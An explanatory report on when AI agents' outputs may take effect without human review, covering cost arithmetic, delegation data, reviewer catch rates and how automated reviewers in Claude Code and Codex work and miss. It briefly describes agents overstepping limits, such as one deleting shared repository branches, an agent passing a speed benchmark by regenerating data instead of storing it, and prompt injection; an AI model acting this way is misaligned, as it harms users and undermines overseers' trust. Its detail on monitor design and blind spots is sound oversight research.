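# Human review in automated AI deployment: when production systems can release outputs without oversight, and the assurance needed to justify it

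## What it means to release AI output without review

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as by running code, querying a database or sending a message. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do routine office work. The usual safeguard is for a person to read the work before it takes effect. Agents now produce work faster than people can read it, so an organisation that uses them heavily must decide which outputs may take effect without human approval, and what evidence would justify that.

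### Outputs, releases and gates

An output is anything an agent produces that could change something outside the system that made it. Release is the moment when that change happens. For example, a refund in an agent's draft is released when the payment system executes it and the money moves. A gate is a check that an output must pass before release, and it can be performed by a test suite, a second AI model or a person. Release without review means that an output has passed automated gates but no person has checked it.

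The smallest thing an agent can release is a single action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). It takes effect within moments, and an agent may issue hundreds in a day. Most are harmless, but one can delete a production database. A larger unit is a work product, such as a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase), which combines the results of many actions into something a colleague can read at leisure. It takes effect when a person or a program merges it, and a later change can usually undo the merge. An agent can also release a decision about a person, such as a refund or a prescription. A company can correct a wrong refund but can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed, and in either case the loss can fall on somebody who had no say in how the organisation checks its agents.

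A single workflow can include human review of some outputs and not others. A team at Adobe uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build and verify its pricing pages for more than 90 countries. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent runs commands without a person approving each one, but engineers still review the finished pull requests.

It also helps to distinguish who makes a decision, who checks it and who has the authority to release it. Liu, Lin and colleagues make these distinctions in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, a review of software that allocates machines, crews and other scarce capacity over time. A component that can only veto a schedule does not decide what is in it. A system in daily use may still rely on a person to release its schedules, so the number of deployed systems is a poor guide to how many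 run unreviewed. They conclude that better model performance does not by itself justify more authority to release. They propose that it also matters whether checking and recovery can finish before the deadline, and whether the people with authority to release have the information they need and are accountable for the result. Their evidence comes from scheduling and they have yet to test this proposal, but the distinctions apply readily to agents.

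### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each output before release. Only review at this point can prevent the whole loss, but it is also the slowest kind of review, because every case waits for the reviewer, even though the great majority have nothing wrong.

Alternatively, the person can watch the agent work and interrupt it. This suits long tasks whose effects build up gradually, such as an hour of edits to a private copy of the code. It does not protect against one fast command that destroys data, because the damage is done before anyone has read the command.

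Alternatively, the person can check a sample of outputs after release. The sampled outputs have already taken effect by then, but the organisation can estimate how often the agent goes wrong and limit how long a fault runs unnoticed, though that limit is looser than people tend to expect. Suppose one output in 200 is bad, a reviewer reads 5% of all outputs, and the reviewer recognises 60% of the bad ones they read. On average, the reviewer then catches one bad output for every 6,700 or so released, of which about 33 are bad.

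### When a review pays for itself

Whether to put a person before release is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an output is bad, L the loss if a bad one takes effect, d the reviewer's catch rate (the share of bad outputs that the reviewer stops) and c the cost of a review, including the delay and the good outputs that the reviewer wrongly sends back. Without review, the expected loss on a case is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c and still suffers the bad outputs that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtract one from the other and the rule is to review a case when

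p × d × L > c.

If 0.5% of an agent's outputs are bad and each bad output costs $20,000, the expected loss without review is $100 per case. A $50 review then saves money only if the reviewer catches more than half of the bad outputs. A reviewer who catches 60% prevents $60 of expected loss per case, $10 more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 15% prevents only $15. Over 10,000 cases, the second reviewer would stop seven or eight of the 50 bad outputs, and the organisation would spend $500,000 on review to avoid $150,000 in losses.

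The low figure is realistic, since paid testers in one experiment by Anthropic stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Arguments about removing review usually focus on how good the model has become, which concerns p. But the catch rate matters equally to the product, and a firm that has never measured it cannot know whether its reviewers are worth their cost.

The rule only compares review with no review, so when it favours dropping review, releasing the output may still be unsafe. In the example with the weak reviewer, the organisation should drop the review, but it will then lose $100 a case. If the work is worth less than that, it should not release the output at all. An organisation usually has other options, such as finding a better reviewer or reducing L by making bad outputs easier to undo.

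The formula omits several things that matter, including accountability. A customer refused a refund, or a patient given the wrong drug, may be owed an explanation from a person who made the decision, and d does not include the value of that explanation.

Review also helps an organisation learn, because people who read outputs discover requirements that nobody had written down. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Reviewers also supply the data from which an organisation estimates p. If it removes them without introducing sampling, its estimate soon goes out of date as the system changes.

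The most serious omission from an expected value is whether a loss can be undone. A one-in-200 chance of losing $20,000 and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100. A firm can budget for the smaller loss and absorb it repeatedly, but it may not survive the larger one, and if the loss is someone's life, any dollar figure is doubtful. Averages also hide clustering. Fifty unrelated mistakes spread over a year and one mistake repeated for fifty customers in a minute give the same p, and Krentsel and colleagues warn that automated deployment spreads a wrongly accepted change quickly and at scale. For cases like these, an organisation needs a separate limit on the worst outcome, regardless of the expected loss.

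### How much people already delegate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of current practice. It combines records of Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran it on full auto-approve, with no manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%.

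Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted the agent on 5% of turns, and more experienced users on about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, with beginners approving each step and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

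The news site The Decoder was less impressed by the same numbers, remarking that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption. But interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors users catch. When Anthropic sorted half a million of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had what they needed and wanted to continue alone. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more steering even if the users were no more vigilant. The study shows that people move from approving to watching, but it does not show how much they catch.

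The tool calls give a broader but less detailed view. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That figure is better read as an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls, and when staff checked its work, they found that it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers, but in a sample that size, this is still about 8,000 actions.

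Involvement also fell as the work grew more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the hardest. If complex work goes wrong more often and does more harm when it does, the p × d × L rule would favor more involvement in those tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes unworkable as the steps multiply. In the rule's terms, c has grown faster than p × d × L. Most turns are short (the median is about 45 seconds), but the longest turn in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

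Delegation had gone further by the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions then began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. These rates don't measure how well users catch mistakes, since nobody knows how many of the prompts or plans deserved a refusal. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage much more with a proposal they can argue with than with repeated requests to run commands.

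In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic published these numbers to explain the August change, so it had an interest in justifying it. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

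In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Most of the delegation described so far concerns single actions, but some companies now merge certain pull requests without human approval.

### Why the outputs still need checking

Review would matter little if agents were almost never wrong. For code, the most direct evidence of how often they are wrong comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It measures whether a project's maintainers, who decide what enters its codebase, would merge an AI-written change, whereas older benchmarks measure whether the change passes the tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of the repository and a single issue to resolve, with no person steering it.

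Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and split the grading criteria into blockers and non-blockers. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as a wrong result, a broken feature elsewhere or edits to files the task didn't require changing. Non-blockers cover matters like style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

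One task was to create a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. A user would see the same text, so no test of the program's current behaviour would find the fault. The maintainer had made this a blocker because if anyone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move.

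Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks from more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Many of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instruction names a bug in one place and related code has the same bug, a careful engineer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison.

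The 49.1% score is the share of patches that clear every blocker multiplied by the average mark among those patches. The average mark cannot exceed 100%, so 49.1% is the minimum share that cleared the blockers, not an estimate of the share fit to merge. If the successful patches averaged 80%, about 61% cleared the blockers and 39% failed. The failure rate is also not an estimate of p for an ordinary company, because Cognition chose hard tasks and exacting judges. Many of the failures would do no immediate harm but would make the codebase harder to change.

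Small losses can still justify review when they are frequent. Suppose 39% of patches fail a blocker and each failure means $500 of later rework. A reviewer who catches 60% of these failures saves an average of $117 a patch, more than twice the $50 the review costs. These failures call for a different reviewer than the rare $20,000 accident does, one who knows the codebase and has time to read.

Better tests would close only part of the gap because, as Krentsel and colleagues explain, an automated check compares a program with written requirements, under assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. A program can pass even if the requirements leave out something people want or the assumptions are wrong. They describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times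 faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated each one when it was requested. The written requirements did not say that the program must store values, and nobody had tested it with data that a real customer might supply.

Even a formal proof would have left that fault in place if it rested on the same requirements and test data. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more AI reviewers does not remove the risk either when they all work from the same incomplete documents. A person who knows what the store is for has information that those documents lack, and that is a better reason to keep someone in the process than any general claim that humans pay better attention.

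Human approval is a modest standard. When Cognition built its benchmark, it started its reference solutions from changes that the projects had adopted, and its auditors kept finding edge cases that those changes handled wrongly. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the original change. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the existing code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

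## How often human reviewers catch a bad output

Researchers can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from ordinary records, because a bad output that someone approves looks the same in the log as a good one. Instead, they plant faults and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One planted command per session

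A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

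Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% (about 6) of the 116 that it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116.

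Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner and also be more likely to miss the command. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to swap in the planted command.

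It is unclear how well the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code, and developers may read more carefully when their own database is at stake, but people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells auto mode, which did better than the testers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI coding tools, found the result on human approval easy to believe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attack.

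Anthropic examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

### Permission prompts and plans

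The 97% approval rate for permission prompts is weak evidence of poor review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 were dangerous. The planted command is better evidence because reviewers certainly should have rejected it.

Many users seem to see little value in approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without one, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

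Users reject 39% of plans, and they are much better placed to review plans than individual commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user knows better than anyone whether that is what they wanted. There are far fewer plans than commands, users often have reason to object to them, and changing course is easy because the agent has not built anything yet. A permission prompt, by contrast, may be the user's eightieth that day and concern a line of shell code that is almost certainly fine. This is a reason to focus human attention on intentions and finished work before individual commands.

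### Why people miss rare faults

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for rare targets. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The founding study is Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose four-fold in a simulated baggage check when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates that climb from 10% to 30–40% or more when only the frequency of targets changes.

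Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses. If an agent gets one output in 200 wrong, its errors are about as rare as cancers in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four per 1,000 women.

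Most of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people demand before they object, and much less from a change in what they can see. Signal detection theory, the usual model for such decisions, shows how large this change can be. Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, a number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for good cases and on 2 for bad ones. If p is the share of bad cases, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object when the number exceeds

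1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p).

When half the cases are bad, the threshold is 1 and the reviewer misses 16% of the bad ones. When one case in 100 is bad, the threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer misses 90%, despite being just as able to tell good cases from bad. Real people's thresholds shift in the same direction, but by less. Objecting more often would produce more mistakes in total, so the reviewer in the model isn't being careless. But the organisation cares about how much harm mistakes do, not how many there are. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold for that reviewer is 1 again.

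Feedback can strengthen the effect. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became reluctant to report a target only when they were told after each trial whether they were right, because the feedback nearly always confirmed that "nothing here" was the correct answer. Someone who approves an agent's commands probably learns the same lesson, since almost every approved command runs without trouble.

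Adding a second or third reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three people independently catches a fault with probability q, a majority catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. For reviewers who each catch 13.6% of faults, a majority of three would catch about 5%. Letting any one of the three block an output would catch about 35%, but would also stop more good outputs. These figures assume that the reviewers miss faults independently, whereas people who work under the same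 conditions tend to miss the same things.

A person who reviews an agent's work also starts from an answer that already looks finished. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without seeking independent evidence. Complacency, a related problem, is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) connects both to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it while depriving them of the practice they need to step in.

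People also stop paying close attention to approval requests as they pile up, a problem the field calls approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal while also judging the accuracy and safety of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

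### Experiments with people overseeing agents

Most research on rare targets uses pictures, and reading code is a different task. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a fault that made the automated checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

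In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again, but it was often the wrong step. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in about half of the cases (35 of 71), recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test.

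Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Two-thirds of the agent's outputs were faulty, so the rarity of defects can't explain the misses.

Reviewers also lack context when an approval prompt shows only the agent's next step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what people need to see to refuse such requests. Each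 of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half the requests were malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
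| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each display. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

Even with the barest display, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the low-prevalence effect would predict a higher rate when half the requests are bad. For the same reason, the table probably overstates how well the same displays would work in daily use.

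With the best display, people refused 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than with the short description, but also six more of every 100 harmless ones. That drawback looks small when unsafe and harmless requests are evenly split. If only one request in 200 were unsafe and the same rates held, though, people would refuse about 38 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. Those extra refusals are worthwhile if the unsafe action would wipe a database, but not if it would misname a file.

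A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with this display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process had been reasonable.

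Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a human therefore shouldn't be assumed to make a system safer, but how the finding applies to a gate depends on whether the person can overrule the machine's refusals. A person who can do so can lower the catch rate by reversing correct refusals. If the person can only add refusals, the catch rate can't fall, although the organisation still loses the time spent on review and any good outputs that the person stops.

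### Review in open-source AI projects

Experiments can't show whether people are reviewing less as agents write more code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield looked for signs of this in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026, and counted only reviews by people within eight weeks of a pull request being opened. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests were AI-written. The true share may be higher because they identified AI-written changes by the traces that coding tools leave.

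The share of pull requests that got a human review barely changed between early 2024 and June 2026, going from about 78% to about 79% for changes with no sign of AI. The share was typically eight points lower for changes with signs of AI, but that gap disappears when the averages give more weight to repositories with more core contributors. The share fell sharply, from about 50% to 20%, for 42 "fleet" accounts that submit pull requests in bulk. It fell less for these accounts, to around 40%, in repositories that were active throughout the period. Bodkin and colleagues define fleet accounts by volume alone, so some of them may not use AI agents.

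The number of comments reviewers left per thousand lines of code did fall. By June 2026 it was at 46% of its early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI, and at 36% of the same baseline for changes with signs of AI. Part of the drop came from pull requests getting longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change with no sign of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per reviewed change fell from roughly 1.45 to 1.1.

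Comments are also an imperfect measure of how closely reviewers read, and a worse one of how many faults they catch. A reviewer may read closely and find nothing to criticise, and an automated reviewer may already have dealt with the small points. Outside the fleet accounts, only 20–26% of merged pull requests had any inline human comment, and the web-hosting company Vercel also found that most reviews left no comment. Public projects may differ from the private code of AI companies. The study is good evidence that the volume of code has outgrown the discussion of it, but it doesn't show how many more bad changes got through.

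### What people catch that automated checks miss

The best argument for human review in these studies comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants caught 39% of the 71 silent defects. All 71 had passed the automated checks, so without the participants none would have been caught. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include mixed upper- and lower-case text, tested that requirement and found the fault. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing because a good automated check already screened for the same thing, commands that are dangerous on their face. People add more when the fault is that the output doesn't match what someone wanted.

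People sometimes do not know what they want until they see a result, so even a better model cannot always check its work against their preferences first. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies often changed their idea of a correct answer while the agent was working, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect review to remain necessary for that reason even as models improve.

People can also protect an agent from manipulative web pages. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had participants watch recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on such pages and skip the actions they disagreed with. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental load.

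Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of ordinary code review by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release in three large software projects. The finding is a correlation from a time when people wrote the code, but it suggests that actively participating in review is more useful than simply clicking approve.

### What raises the catch rate

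The simplest way to help reviewers catch bad outputs may be to send them fewer actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In the second system, routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous one needs, although most people assume that system is safer. A filter that removes mostly harmless cases also makes the remaining ones more likely to be bad. If 1,000 actions include five bad ones and the filter forwards 50 actions, including four of the five, the share of bad actions among those the reviewer sees rises from 0.5% to 8%, but nobody reviews the fifth bad action.

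An organisation can also raise the apparent frequency of faults by planting some. Airports do this with software that projects images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners at once when they spot one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. With 50 planted targets scattered among 250 real trials, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the planted ones. A company that plants only destructive commands should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting data leaks.

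The evidence from medical tasks is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Epping and colleagues had more success in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. Raising the share of cancers from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. The best result, with about 9% misses and about 3% false alarms, came from averaging nine people's estimates of how likely each image was to be cancerous and correcting them with a formula fitted to cases with known answers. Nine people per case is too many for most review gates, but an organisation could use the method on a sample of outputs to find out how often its agent goes wrong.

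It is unclear how much extra time helps reviewers catch bad outputs. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But the longer figure includes time spent fixing the defect, so the extra time was partly a result of finding it. Becker and colleagues note that in earlier research, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Extra time probably helps most when the reviewer has a specific question to investigate.

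A recent failure also makes people check more carefully, though perhaps not for long. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Incentives also matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. In a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

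Bodkin and colleagues want to build that accountability into AI development through comprehension audits. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work at short notice and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to generate their answers. If nobody could explain an important part, any release that depended on the work would stop until somebody could. An auditor would need 17 randomly chosen audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. No AI company has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time.

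## Automated reviewers that approve or block in a person's place

An automated reviewer is a model, separate from the agent, that approves the agent's outputs, blocks them, or escalates them to a person. Two of them, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, now stand in for the user of a coding agent and judge individual actions before release. Others comment on finished pull requests.

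In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught 89% of commands that were plainly dangerous. Many harmful actions look routine and are wrong only because the user never agreed to them. Automated reviewers do much worse on these, mostly because they lack information about what the user permits.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, or it may misjudge what a command will affect. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). The model may also have a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice. The company tuned auto mode mainly to catch overeager actions and mistakes, because it had examples of both from its own staff's sessions. In one,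 an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository.

Most actions do not go to the reviewing model. In the March design, the agent can read files and search code without review because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that people can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer go to the reviewing model. Users' standing permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

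The reviewer is a second Claude model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps out any text an attacker has planted in the tool output. But it also leaves the reviewer without some facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

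The review has two stages. First, the model gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to block when in doubt, and anything it allows runs at once. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and pushing code straight to the main branch. Then it checks for exceptions and for the user's permission. Under its instructions, "clean up my branches" is not permission for a batch delete. A user can authorise most actions, but auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

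When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get round the decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no person is present, it stops instead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some actions require a person in every mode, including the use of any tool that the user has set a rule to ask about.

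Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The second agent treats the first one's instructions as though they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

### How Auto-review works

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands without review. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside those limits, such as contact a website. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as changing only the reviewer, so these requests go to a second agent instead of a person and the sandbox stays the same.

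This second agent receives more information than Anthropic's reviewer does. It gets the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their output, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only actions. The extra information helps it identify what a command will affect, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

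In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI explains that Auto-review, Codex's automated reviewer, can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. When it denies a request, the main agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex abandons the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can overrule a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if the policy forbids an override.

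*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

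That saves a lot of attention, but it doesn't show how accurate the reviewer is, because OpenAI does not report how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer also doesn't check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage files it has permission to edit.

### What the companies measured

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or that came to light afterwards. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

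The second stage accounts for many of these misses. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, about twenty times the full system's rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

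Even a reviewer that wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions can make more wrong blocks than correct ones. If one in 1,000 actions that reach the reviewer is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions it would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. This is a good reason to send a blocked action back to the agent instead of stopping the session. It also makes the number of blocks weak evidence that a reviewer is useful. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that auto mode is useful, but most of those denials could be mistakes.

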